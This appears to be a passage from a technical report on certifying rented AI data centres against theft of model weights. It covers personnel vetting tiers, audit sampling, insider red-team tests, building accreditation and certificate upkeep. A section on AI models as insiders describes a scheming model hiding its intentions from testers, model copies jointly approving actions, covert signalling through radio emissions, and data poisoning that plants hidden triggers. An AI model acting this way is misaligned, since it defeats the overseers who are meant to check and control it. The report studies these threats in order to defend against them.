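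### The SL5 draft's five personnel tiers

Thiergart and colleagues propose rating every job by the access it gives to protected models and critical infrastructure. Their five Sensitivity Levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary company access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights. They are separate from RAND's levels, which rate defences.

| Tier | Screening | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
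|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Heavier | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Heavier | Also dual authorisation and giving notice of travel |
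| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; repeated every 13 months | Intensive, covering each use of restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the one that applicants for US government clearances fill in, but the company may check the answers only against sources it can legally consult.

The draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems, and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Two people must also approve critical operations involving protected models. If the operation involves weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian, and technology such as split keys must enforce the rule. The technician in the laboratory's second claim works alone during maintenance visits, which would break the requirement for two people to be present. The operator would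 have to send two people to every repair or have one of its own custodians accompany the technician.

An assessor could check much of this from records, but the records would not cover the time between screenings. If a recruiter approaches a custodian the week after a screening, the site relies on monitoring for about a year until the next one. NIST's guidance, which the draft includes, says that personnel records matter here because disputes with colleagues and lasting resentment precede some insider crimes, but warns that using those records raises privacy concerns. The unsolved problems that Thiergart and colleagues list include monitoring in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, and screening people who are not US citizens.

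Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private vetting is enough against the attackers they consider, and call it "inherently limited". A company cannot simply buy government vetting. RAND explains that applicants for a US security clearance need a job that requires classified information and a federal agency as sponsor. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest classified contracts, information sharing with the government, or new legal powers.

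Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft in June 2026. The current version of the screening control, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, offers two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff, which would provide the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The other is the SenL system, which a company can use on its own. The Task Force still describes vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research", so an assessor has no settled standard for those tiers.

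Experts in RAND's study of algorithmic know-how also rated recruitment and personnel weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The study calls for vetting to government standards at its two highest levels, and RAND warns that some measures may be impossible without government help. Know-how leaks more easily than model weights, so the ratings may overstate the danger to the weights.

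Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff among the possible forms of support. But government vetting can also fail, as it did with Ana Montes. The two-person rule is valuable because it does not depend on vetting being right about everyone.

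### Whether a control works every day

An operator might require a manager to approve each request for a cabinet key. The rule is well designed if the manager knows which repairs are due and refuses requests that don't match. It works in practice if someone does this on every shift, including when the manager is on holiday. A control can also be carried out every time without protecting anything, as when a manager signs each request unread and still produces a complete file of approvals.

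To judge the design, the assessor reads the rule, interviews the people involved and follows one request from start to finish. To judge daily operation, the assessor needs records covering several months. There are usually too many to read, so auditors take a sample, ideally at random from the full list of key requests. A missing or late approval counts as an exception. If software enforces the rule, auditors may test one case and then check that nobody changed the settings during the period.

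Suppose the auditor samples 25 approvals and finds no exceptions. If the operator skips the approval in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that all 25 are in order is:

(1 − *p*)²⁵

If the operator skips 5% of approvals, a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of showing no failures, so the auditor could easily miss the problem. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, which is *p* ≈ 0.113. A clean sample of 25 therefore supports only the claim that the operator skips fewer than about 11% of approvals. At a site where staff open cabinets 10,000 times a year, more than 1,000 of those openings could still be unapproved.

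A single theft is much harder to catch this way. If one of the 10,000 openings was a theft, the chance that the sample of 25 includes it is 25/10,000, or 0.25%.

| Approvals sampled, none with exceptions | Failure rate is below, at 95% confidence | Chance that the sample includes one theft among 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 0.25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of drawing that one event, the auditor would have to examine 9,500 of the 10,000.

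An auditor who samples access requests may miss a theft even when the sample includes the visit when it happened, because a technician who steals during a genuine repair leaves a proper request and approval. A technician who borrows a key without asking leaves no request, so the theft is missing from the list the auditor samples. The auditor can deal with the second case by picking openings from the cabinet's sensor log and asking for the approval behind each.

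Sampling is a good way to measure how often busy or forgetful staff skip a step. This rate matters because at a site where one approval in ten is missing, a thief's missing approval won't stand out. But the calculation assumes that failures occur at random, and a thief can choose a time and method that leave the records in order.

### Exercises with a pretend insider

In an insider red-team exercise, an assessor watches someone with a real employee's access try to steal something. For the rented servers, the tester would receive a technician's badge, a cabinet key, an administrator's account, and whatever tools one person can carry. A director of the operator would sign a letter authorising the exercise, and the staff on duty would know nothing about it.

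The tester could try to fit a harmless board into a memory slot during a maintenance visit, as a DDRop attacker would, and leave it there. The assessor would note whether anyone challenged the tester, whether opening the cabinet raised an alert, and how many days passed before someone found the board. If nobody found it within a month, the laboratory would have good reason to reject the claim about the dishonest technician, even if the operator had a clean SOC 2 report.

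Failed attempts are weaker evidence. Suppose the operator's staff catch the tester in all five attempts, and every attempt has the same chance of success. The calculation used for the key approvals then gives an upper limit of 45% for that chance, at 95% confidence. In practice the exercise is more informative than this suggests, because a good tester looks for the weakest point instead of sampling at random. A report should describe the routes the tester tried, so that readers can judge what was left untested.

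A tester also has only days to learn a routine that a real insider may have had years to learn, and does not risk prison if caught. Recruitment is even harder to imitate. An assessor can arrange for a friendly stranger to offer a technician well-paid consulting work and see whether the technician reports it. But offering staff real bribes to steal would raise serious legal and ethical problems, so no exercise is likely to measure how many would accept.

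*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on the risk of secret changes to AI models, recommends that teams from the US intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' infrastructure. Such teams would resemble the laboratory's state-backed attacker much more closely than a commercial firm could. But the operator might object to letting them into a building that other customers also use, some of them foreign, and the teams' findings might be secret.

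### AI models as insiders

Some of the laboratory's insiders may be AI models. If the laboratory lets an AI agent write and install software on the rented servers, the agent needs a login much like an engineer's. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider. The draft sets no specific controls for this threat yet, but they expect later versions to address it. An early *SL5 Control Catalog* included "AI as Insider Threat" as an assumption that readers could select.

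Several of the draft's general measures would restrict a model anyway. AI models must run their experiments in confined environments, away from the systems that hold the weights. Only tested and signed code may run next to the weights, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow any attempt to copy them. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that an advanced model might send hidden signals through a computer's radio emissions, which the draft's shielded racks would block.

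The controls on people are harder to adapt to AI models. A model has no employment history to check and no referees to interview. Testing its behaviour is the nearest substitute, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that a scheming model could hide its intentions from its testers. Dual authorisation also loses its value if both approvals come from copies of the same model, because the copies share the same faults. An assessor can already ask for a list of every account that an AI agent uses, and check that the system never counts an agent's approval as one of the two.

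A human insider could also make the model itself act as an insider. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks in which someone plants malicious examples in the training data so that the finished model works for the attacker. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The laboratory can record a fingerprint of its finished weights and check the copy on the rented servers against it, which would reveal any later change by the technician. But the fingerprint would still match if one of the laboratory's own engineers had corrupted the training data, so an assessor of the integrity claim also has to ask who could add to that data and who reviewed the additions.

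## Certifying the site where the system runs

Even with good staff records, the AI laboratory would know little about the room where its servers stand. When evaluators passed the operator's processor, they assumed that someone guards the room, that the operator has switched on the right settings, and that administrators follow the vendor's instructions. Installation certification, as the Ware Report defined it, means checking on site whether the actual doors, machines and people meet these conditions. Assessors say an assumption is "discharged" when the evidence for it is good enough, and the laboratory can then rely on that assumption.

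Murdoch and colleagues quote a rule from Ware's task force that keeps this work manageable. Once a design has passed its tests, inspectors need only confirm that each machine built to it has all its safeguards and that they work. A site assessor therefore doesn't have to repeat the testing laboratory's attacks with lasers and probes. Murdoch and colleagues also found that people often treat the site check as an afterthought and do it with far less rigour than the product test. That may have been tolerable while the product provided most of the protection. DDRop showed that a processor cannot keep out someone who reaches its memory slots, so the AI laboratory needs a site check at least as rigorous as the chip's evaluation.

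### How other fields inspect sites

US intelligence agencies keep some of their most sensitive material in rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, and its technical standards set the rules for these rooms. The site's security manager describes the room in a long checklist, with drawings of its walls, doors, locks and alarms. An accrediting official, who answers to an intelligence agency, approves the construction plan, sends inspectors to the finished room and decides whether to accredit it for use.

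A companion standard covers reciprocal use, in which other agencies accept the first agency's decision instead of inspecting the room again. A private company needs an agency to sponsor the room for classified work before it can get accreditation. The AI laboratory's weights are not classified, so it cannot get its room accredited unless it takes on government work.

The payments industry inspects sites that hold no government secrets. Banks and their contractors load secret keys into card terminals, and anyone who copied those keys could read customers' PINs. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, publishes rules for these sites. Private assessors whom the council has qualified visit the key-loading room, check its locks and cameras, and read the records of who held which part of each key. The rules call for two people to enter the room together and for an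 alarm if one stays there alone. The card companies then decide whether to accept the assessor's findings.

This is the closest match to the rented data centre, since several firms depend on a room that only one of them controls. Murdoch and colleagues warn that when responsibility is spread this widely, the customer often takes the blame for a fraud. In the data centre, the AI laboratory would be in the customer's position, because it would lose the weights whoever was at fault.

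Common Criteria evaluators also visit the sites of the product's maker. For many products, including smart-card chips, they check the offices where engineers design the product and the factories that make it. They look at locks, visitor rules, staff procedures and the handling of design files, because an attacker who altered the design there would compromise every copy. The certification body accepts the result along with the rest of the evaluation, and for some chip makers it will reuse one site audit across several products. These audits can support the laboratory's assumption that nobody tampered with a chip at the factory, but they don't cover the product after it leaves the maker, so they provide no evidence about the hall where the operator runs the system.

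ISO/IEC TR 19791, a technical report, is meant to close that gap by extending the Common Criteria method to systems in use. Assessors divide a working system into areas with different security needs, called domains, and examine the management rules, staff procedures, physical measures and technology in each. The organisation's managers then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. This is almost exactly what the rented servers need. But the report gives guidance and has no certification scheme of its own, so the operator could follow it fully and still have no certificate that a stranger would recognise.

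| Model | Who inspects | What they look at | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 | Inspectors for an intelligence agency | Construction, locks, alarms, emissions, procedures | The agency's accrediting official; other agencies by reciprocal use |
| Payment key-handling sites | Qualified private assessors | Key-loading rooms, key records, dual control | The card companies |
| Common Criteria site audits | The product's evaluators | The maker's design offices and factories | The certification body |
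| ISO/IEC TR 19791 | Whichever assessor the organisation chooses | The whole working system, by domain | The organisation's own managers |

### The SL5 draft's building rules

Thiergart and colleagues based their draft on NIST's control catalogue, except for the building rules, which they took from ICD 705 because the catalogue has no direct equivalent. They call any area where staff may store or process protected models a Red Zone. An area with no network path to those models is a Black Zone, and one building can contain both. An engineer's office in another city counts as a Red Zone if its computers connect to the protected network.

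The main requirements for a Red Zone are:

- A sealed enclosure. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and the builders must not leave gaps around ducts, pipes and power lines. The barrier must also muffle sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes demand them, and even then they must not open.
- Entry vestibules. Each entrance has two interlocking doors with a small space between them, asks for more than one proof of identity, and has sensors to detect a second person following the first.
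- Alarm response. Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Someone must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in government-approved containers and left.
- Shielding against emissions. To limit side channels, the walls contain radio shielding, the power supply has its own conditioning equipment, and staff may not use wireless devices. Racks that handle the weights need shielded cabinets as well.
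- Protected cables. Traffic from the systems that hold the weights leaves through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues also want outer layers, such as fences and controlled areas, so that guards are likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the Red Zone.

Whether guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes can decide whether a theft succeeds. Suppose a burglar sets off the alarm at the hall door, then takes 2 minutes to reach the cabinet, 1 to force it, 3 to fit a DDRop board and 1 to leave. The burglar is gone after 7 minutes, so guards who arrive within 5 would interrupt the theft, but guards who arrive after 15 would be too late. A sensor on the outer fence that detected the burglar 4 minutes earlier would give the guards 11 minutes, which is still less than 15. An assessor should hold the hall to the 5-minute limit,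 because a running server has readable weights in its memory and an ordinary rack is not a government-approved container.

A written promise to respond within 5 minutes is weak evidence that help will arrive that quickly. An operator that relies on the police depends on people it does not employ. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece by a writer with decades in policing, says that a company's emergency plan doesn't show whether the local force has the staff, training or information to respond. The writer also asks who can authorise emergency access. An assessor should ask this too, because a fire alarm, even a false one, could bring a crew of strangers to the servers. The best evidence is an unannounced night drill that the assessor starts and times.

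Most of these rules target people who are not allowed in the room. The operator's technician has a badge, passes through the vestibule alone as the rules intend, and sets off no alarm, so only the requirement that two people be present limits what the technician can do. Shielding and protected cables matter mostly for the claim about the state-backed team, whose members might eavesdrop from a neighbouring building. Neither can make up for a weak network like DigiNotar's.

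The AI laboratory could not turn its part of the operator's hall into a Red Zone by putting a cage around the racks. Wire mesh is not a continuous barrier, and other customers' technicians would need escorts who hold the draft's highest personnel tier. Thiergart and colleagues focus on work with long lead times, such as construction, because companies cannot do it at short notice. They have not settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share, how much shielding a rack needs, or whether the systems holding weights need their own rack, room or building. An assessor inspecting a site today would have to make those decisions alone.

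### Who should approve the building

Thiergart and colleagues borrow ICD 705 with three substitutions. They replace classified information with protected models and secrets, government clearance with their own top personnel tier, and the accrediting official with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. They list the last change among their open questions and ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

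The company that runs the system has a conflict of interest in deciding whether its site is secure, because its security chief reports to executives who lose money each day the building stays closed. The models covered by the SL5 draft could also harm people far outside the company if another state stole them. Still, there is a reasonable case for letting the company decide. Its security chief knows the building, can examine a change within hours, and will have to explain any theft. Ware's task force also wanted inspectors to act for the head of the department or agency responsible for running the system, though that agency was protecting secrets for which it was itself responsible.

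Allowing the site security manager to approve the site is harder to defend. Under ICD 705, the site security manager prepares the evidence and someone else decides whether it is good enough, but the draft lets one person do both. If that person overlooked a gap above the ceiling tiles when writing the checklist, they would probably overlook it again when approving the room.

An outside accreditor would add a second opinion from someone who has seen other sites and can refuse accreditation. Customers, insurers and governments could also rely on one decision, as US agencies do under reciprocal use, instead of each sending inspectors. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests that outside accreditation only works if the company neither chooses nor directly pays the accreditor.

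The outside accreditor would also cause delay. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach its security level within six months of deciding to do so. If the queue to accredit buildings were as long as the one for FIPS reviews, the wait alone could exceed that. The accreditor, like any assessor, would become another insider. Thiergart and colleagues expect that ICD 705 would need updating and supplementing for AI data centres, so accreditors with relevant experience may be scarce.

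*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. If an outside official had to approve every replacement, the servers would stand idle. It would be sensible for an outsider to approve the building and the repair procedure, which change slowly, and leave individual repairs to the company's security chief. The outsider could then return unannounced to check whether staff follow the procedure.

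A rented site also raises the question of who should approve it, because the laboratory and the operator each have a security chief. The operator's chief knows the hall but does not own the weights, and by approving the site would be vouching for their own employer. The laboratory's chief has the right incentive but no authority over the building. The laboratory should therefore make the final decision to accept the site, based on evidence from an assessor whom the operator did not choose alone.

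### What RAND, NIST and ETSI published in 2026

Three organisations published documents on securing AI computing in the summer of 2026, and an operator might cite any of them to a customer. Common security standards had not been designed for AI training, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a comparison by the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute. Companies either treat their AI sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessment. The institute studied sites with one owner and one user, and warned that other kinds of ownership make the problem more complex. Rented servers involve at least two companies, not counting the landlord.

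RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a new kind of building for running trained models, designed to resist attackers in RAND's fifth class. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separated parts and connect them through data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. They would keep features to a minimum and use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical parts behave as specified.

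The SL5 draft's network has no outside connections, but a system in RAND's building could answer questions from outside. RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the building unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The AI laboratory could not run an ordinary commercial service there, with frequent software updates and other customers nearby.

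RAND says that engineers could build such a site today from proven technologies, but it urges organisations to begin detailed design and prototypes. The individual technologies are therefore better tested than a complete site. Even with a perfect proof, a site inspector would still have work to do, because a proof about a diode's circuit does not show that the installer fitted it the right way round, or that nobody later bypassed it with an ordinary cable.

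NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, appeared in July 2026. Public comments closed on 25 September, and no final version had appeared by early October. The draft covers the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a related project. For now, it therefore omits most of what installation certification has to check.

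The draft is still useful to an inspector for the threats it describes. One comes from the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on a server's main circuit board. Administrators use it to remotely restart the server, change how it starts up and install firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A site assessor should therefore trace the separate network that connects these controllers and find out who can reach it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends guarding that network as one of the most privileged systems on the site.

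Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from malicious customers. They don't consider the building or its owner, who is a fourth party at many rented sites.

Lawyers writing for Mondaq expect the final NIST document to be voluntary for private companies but say it could enter government procurement rules and commercial contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. They add that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but focuses mostly on operators. A future contract might therefore require the operator to supply evidence that the AI laboratory can now only request.

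*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), or TS 104 033, from the European standards body ETSI, has the most specific requirements of the three. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June. It is for designers of computers that run AI in data centres or smaller installations elsewhere. It requires makers to disable external physical interfaces such as debugging ports after manufacture, and designers to limit access through the remaining ones to authorised people. It also bans remote use of an all-powerful administrator's account and requires the machine to check its own software as it starts.

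These rules would make attacks harder for the operator's technician but would not stop a DDRop attack. The attacker's board goes into a memory slot, which a server needs to work, and a technician standing at the machine does not need remote access. Several measures that matter more to the laboratory are only recommendations. ETSI says a platform "should" let each customer manage its own keys, support decryption tied to particular accelerators, and check a model for changes before running it. A maker could leave out all three and still meet the mandatory rules. An operator that claims to follow the specification should therefore list which recommendations it adopted.

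According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, described the requirements as being "for the platform itself". That description is accurate, because they do not cover the building or the people in it.

| Document | Type | Covers the building and staff? | Can someone certify against it now? |
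|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's secure inference data centre | A design strategy | Partly, through restricted physical access | No; it is a proposal, not a standard |
| NIST draft SP 800-239 | A threat analysis with basic recommendations | No; left to a related project | No; it is a draft without testable requirements |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Technical requirements for the platform | No | Not under an established scheme; a testing laboratory could check a machine against the mandatory rules |
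| SL5 draft, for comparison | Additions to NIST's control catalogue | Yes | Only by the company's own security chief |

If the operator offers a "certificate" for any of these documents, the AI laboratory should ask who issued it and under what scheme. A private report that a server meets ETSI's mandatory rules might still be useful if the testing laboratory describes what it tried. For the hall, an assessor could use the physical and personnel controls in NIST's main catalogue, which FedRAMP assessors already use, and add the alarm drill and two-person rule from the SL5 draft. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the catalogue's strictest standard set of controls and documenting where AI hardware needs something different.

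### Assumptions and evidence for the rented servers

Suppose the operator leases a floor of the building from a landlord, who employs the guards at the front door, holds master keys and runs the cooling plant. The laboratory has a contract with the operator but no agreement with the landlord.

The assessor first collects the assumptions from the security targets and policies behind each certificate. The table lists the kinds of assumption that apply to the processor, the key-storage module and the virtual firewall, along with the evidence that would show that each assumption holds and the party that has to provide it.

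| Assumption | Evidence at the site | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The machines are the evaluated model, with the evaluated firmware | Serial numbers and firmware versions read from every server and compared with the certificate | Operator |
| The evaluated settings are on | Settings exported while the assessor watches, and an attestation report from each server | Operator; the laboratory checks the reports |
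| Nobody altered the machines during delivery | Delivery records, seal numbers, and memory slots compared with the maker's photographs | Server maker and operator |
| Physical protection matches the value of the data | Inspection of walls, ceilings and doors; a timed alarm drill | Landlord for the building; operator for the hall; laboratory for the value |
| Only authorised people reach the equipment | A list of every key and badge, and cabinet openings matched with work orders | Landlord and operator |
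| Administrators are honest | Screening records help, but nothing at the site can prove it | Nobody |
| The hypervisor keeps customers apart | A separate evaluation, or an assessor's attack from a neighbouring customer's account | Operator |
| Outsiders cannot reach the management network | Cables traced by hand, and a connection attempt from a neighbouring rack | Operator |
| The customer checks attestation reports before sending secrets | A trial with an unapproved machine, which the key service must refuse | Laboratory |

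The assumption about physical protection is the easiest to overlook. The network-device profile leaves the buyer to work out how much security is enough, but the landlord does not know what the weights are worth. A guard at the front desk and a locked stairwell might be proportionate for a firm that stores old invoices. The laboratory has to turn the weights' value into requirements that others can meet, such as a 5-minute response and a rule that nobody opens its cabinets alone. The assessor can then check those requirements instead of judging whether the security is adequate.

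Nothing at the site can show that the assumption of honest administrators holds, and the technician claim supposes that one of them is dishonest. The laboratory should treat the assumption as false and look for a defence that works without it. For the key-storage module, that could be dual authorisation enforced by the device. For the servers, it would be having a second person present, from a different employer if possible, whenever someone opens a cabinet.

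Assessors can get some evidence only by opening machines. Suppose the laboratory rents 50 servers and one of them already contains an attacker's board. An assessor who opens 10 at random has a 20% chance of finding it, and one compromised server may be enough to leak the key to the weights. The assessor should therefore open all 50 at installation. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 12.5 hours and costs little compared with training a new model. After a server passes, the operator can close it with a numbered seal and record the number with the laboratory.

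The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives some support for an inspection at this level of detail. It describes a way for parties who distrust each other to verify how a site uses its AI chips. The design avoids relying on any chip that both sides have to trust, but it still needs guards, access controls and inspectors to ensure that devices are correctly wired and installed. The inspectors don't need to examine the silicon inside. With the rented servers, the laboratory does rely on the processor's own attestation, so it would also need evidence from the chip's maker, such as a Common Criteria site audit, that nobody had tampered with the chip before delivery.

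Few site assessors could do all of this alone. Ware's task force thought that a team of system programmers, hardware and communications specialists and security experts should judge systems case by case. For the rented servers, the team would need someone who knows what a normal memory slot looks like, someone who can test the management network, and someone who has inspected buildings and is likely to notice that the wall between the operator's hall and the landlord's corridor stops at the false ceiling.

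The landlord is the hardest party to get evidence from. The laboratory's contract lets it ask the operator for access to the hall, but the operator can't grant access to the landlord's guardroom or plant room unless its lease allows it. The landlord may refuse because other tenants also expect privacy. The contract could require the operator to obtain inspection rights when it next renews the lease, though that might be years away.

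The operator can reduce its dependence on the landlord. It could fit its own locks and cameras, replace the master-keyed doors to its hall, and keep the landlord's staff out except under escort. The assessor would then treat the landlord as a possible attacker and test whether someone with a master key could break into the hall. The certification would still rest on assumptions about a few things the landlord provides, mainly cooling, power and the walls.

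The laboratory should also find out who owns the building and who runs its control systems. *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to data-centre developers, warns that foreign investors, suppliers and building-management software can all give a hostile state a way in. US authorities can review some foreign investments, but a review would not replace an inspection. If the building-management software also controls the hall's doors, an intruder could unlock them over the network. The operator should put its own doors on a separate system and let the assessor try to open them from the landlord's system.

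After the visit, the assessor should write a statement that lists the servers by serial number, the rooms, the date, the claims tested and every unresolved assumption. The operator signs for the hall, and the landlord, if willing, signs for the building. The laboratory's security chief then accepts or rejects the site, because the laboratory will bear the loss if the judgement is wrong. If the landlord refused the inspectors entry to the guardroom, the assessor should record it as "not inspected" rather than "no exceptions found".

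For the claim about remote attackers, the laboratory could probably accept the site with the landlord's part unresolved, provided that the operator's doors and networks are separate from the landlord's. The claim about technicians requires opening all 50 servers and having a second person at every repair. If the operator can't afford the second person, the laboratory should withdraw that claim. No single site visit can confirm enough assumptions to support the claim about the state-backed team, because the team could have recruited the assessor, altered the servers at the factory or bought the building. The laboratory could keep its most valuable model off the rented servers and run a less capable one there.

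## Keeping a certificate true between inspections

The assessor opens all 50 servers and matches their firmware to the certificates just before the AI laboratory accepts the site. Some of that evidence will be out of date within weeks. If each server holds eight accelerators and one in twenty fails each year, staff will open a server about 20 times a year for that reason alone. Vendors will release new firmware, and the operator will hire technicians whom the assessor never interviewed.

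Attacks also get cheaper even when nothing at the site changes, as attacks on server memory did between 2020 and 2026. Certification schemes deal with ageing certificates through expiry dates and rules about changes, but they differ in how quickly buyers learn of a problem.

### FIPS 140-3 revalidation

A FIPS certificate applies to an exact version of a product, so a vendor that changes the code has to get the new version revalidated.

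How long revalidation takes depends on the size of the change. Under the earlier FIPS 140-2 rules, as atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* explains, a vendor that changed more than 30% of the security-relevant parts needed a full validation. A patch for a publicly catalogued vulnerability could take a faster route, in which the laboratory repeated only the relevant tests, NIST waived its fee, and the certificate kept its old expiry date. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) keeps the 30% threshold. Updates below it join the same first-come, first-served queue as new products, and NIST handles simpler submissions in separate queues that it expects to move faster.

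The main queue can be slow. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL released version 3.5 of its encryption library in April 2025, and the certificate for the library's FIPS component followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. Companies that build OpenSSL into their own products then had to package and test the certified version. Some makers copy the library into their program, so updating OpenSSL on the server doesn't update the program's copy. Hurst points out that the customer has to get a new build from the maker.

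A security chief may therefore have to choose between a patched version without a certificate and a certified version with a known flaw. This choice is hardest for US federal agencies, because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats unvalidated encryption as no protection. An AI laboratory, by contrast, is free to install the patch and record that the certificate no longer applies.

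### The historical list

NIST has limited the life of FIPS certificates since February 2017. A new certificate stays on the Active list for five years, or for two if the product went through the interim review that NIST introduced in 2024 to reduce its backlog. After that, or sooner if the rules change, the certificate moves to another list.

| Status | Why a certificate has it | What US agencies may do |
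|---|---|---|
| Active | The validation is current | Use the product in new and existing systems |
| Historical | The certificate is over five years old, or NIST has changed its rules | Keep the product in existing systems if they accept the risk |
| Revoked | The validation is no longer valid | Stop using the product |

In April 2026, NIST counted more than 1,000 active cryptographic modules out of more than 5,000 it had ever validated, so most of the certificates it had issued were no longer on the Active list.

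A product can become Historical even if it has no flaw and has not changed. On 1 July 2022, many certificates moved to Historical status at once because NIST had tightened its rules on how two devices agree on a shared key, as FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) explains. NIST had announced the change in 2017 and published the new requirements in April 2018.

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a larger change on 21 September 2026, when FIPS 140-2 certificates became Historical. Many replacements were not ready. In July, FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review under FIPS 140-3 and 234 in laboratory testing. It told cloud providers that they could switch early to a module still awaiting approval or stay with the historical one, but had to track the choice as a risk in both cases.

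For storing its keys, the AI laboratory will often do better with a module on the historical list than with one still awaiting validation. Government reviewers accepted the historical module's tamper protection, though under older rules, while the module awaiting validation may still fail. The laboratory should ask the vendor why the certificate was moved to the historical list, because the entry carries the same warning against new agency purchases whether the certificate is old or an algorithm is outdated.

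Some products use cryptographic functions from a separately certified module, called a bound module. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, when the bound module's certificate expires, the product that depends on it also becomes Historical, whatever its own expiry date. A buyer should therefore check both certificates.

An Active entry can also have little bearing on the buyer's question. NIST lists the Go Cryptographic Module, an encryption library, as Active until 12 November 2031, but the same entry marks physical security as not applicable and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. The certificate may therefore stay current for five years without supporting the laboratory's claim about the technician.

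### Common Criteria and SOC 2

Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. If the vendor makes a minor change to the product, it analyses the effect on security and sends the analysis to the certification body, which can issue a maintenance report without a new evaluation. A major change requires evaluators to examine the product again, though they can reuse earlier results.

A maintenance report covers a change to the certified product. Evaluators do not test the product against attacks published since the original certificate unless the vendor commissions a reassessment. A chip with a maintenance report from last month may therefore have last been tested by evaluators four years ago, so buyers should check the date of the most recent vulnerability analysis.

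A SOC 2 Type II report has no expiry date, but the auditor's evidence comes from a fixed period. Suppose the operator's report covers January to December 2026, the auditor signs it at the end of February 2027, and the next report arrives a year later. Just before the new one appears, the AI laboratory is relying on evidence between 14 and 26 months old. Operators often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which their own management states that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not check this statement.

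### How users learn that a certificate has gone

A certificate describes the product as it was when NIST validated it, so NIST's manual tells users to check the product's entry on the NIST website, which NIST updates. A customer with only a PDF from the operator would not see those updates. NIST also posts planned rule changes on a notices page, sometimes years ahead, but the customer has to check that page.

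The EU's version of Common Criteria puts more of the burden on the vendor. A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the vendor deals with a problem. The vendor must tell its purchasers about the suspension and publish the reasons, except for details that would create a security risk. In the rented data centre, though, the purchaser is the operator or the server maker, so the notice might not reach the tenant, as could have happened after EUCLEAK. SOC 2 is weaker still, because it has no public register where a customer could see that an accounting firm had withdrawn a report.

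The laboratory can do most of this work itself. It needs a list of every certified component, with its certificate number and version, and a program that checks the list against the public registers each day. NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptography in the product. The operator's contract should require it to forward any security notice about the servers within one working day.

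### What an attestation report contains

Remote attestation can be repeated every hour, but whether it can fill the gaps between inspections depends on the fields in the report. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) reduces an attestation to three elements: measurements of the software, data supplied by the requester, and the hardware maker's signature. Real reports divide these further. The table uses AMD's SEV-SNP format, and Intel's TDX reports carry much the same information, arranged differently.

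| Field | Contents | What the AI laboratory should check |
|---|---|---|
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by the software inside the virtual machine | That it includes the laboratory's nonce and the fingerprint of the machine's encryption key |
| Measurement | Fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial software | That it matches a version the laboratory approved |
| Policy | Settings such as whether anyone may debug the virtual machine | That debugging is off |
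| Firmware versions | Version numbers of the processor's security firmware | That none is below the laboratory's minimum |
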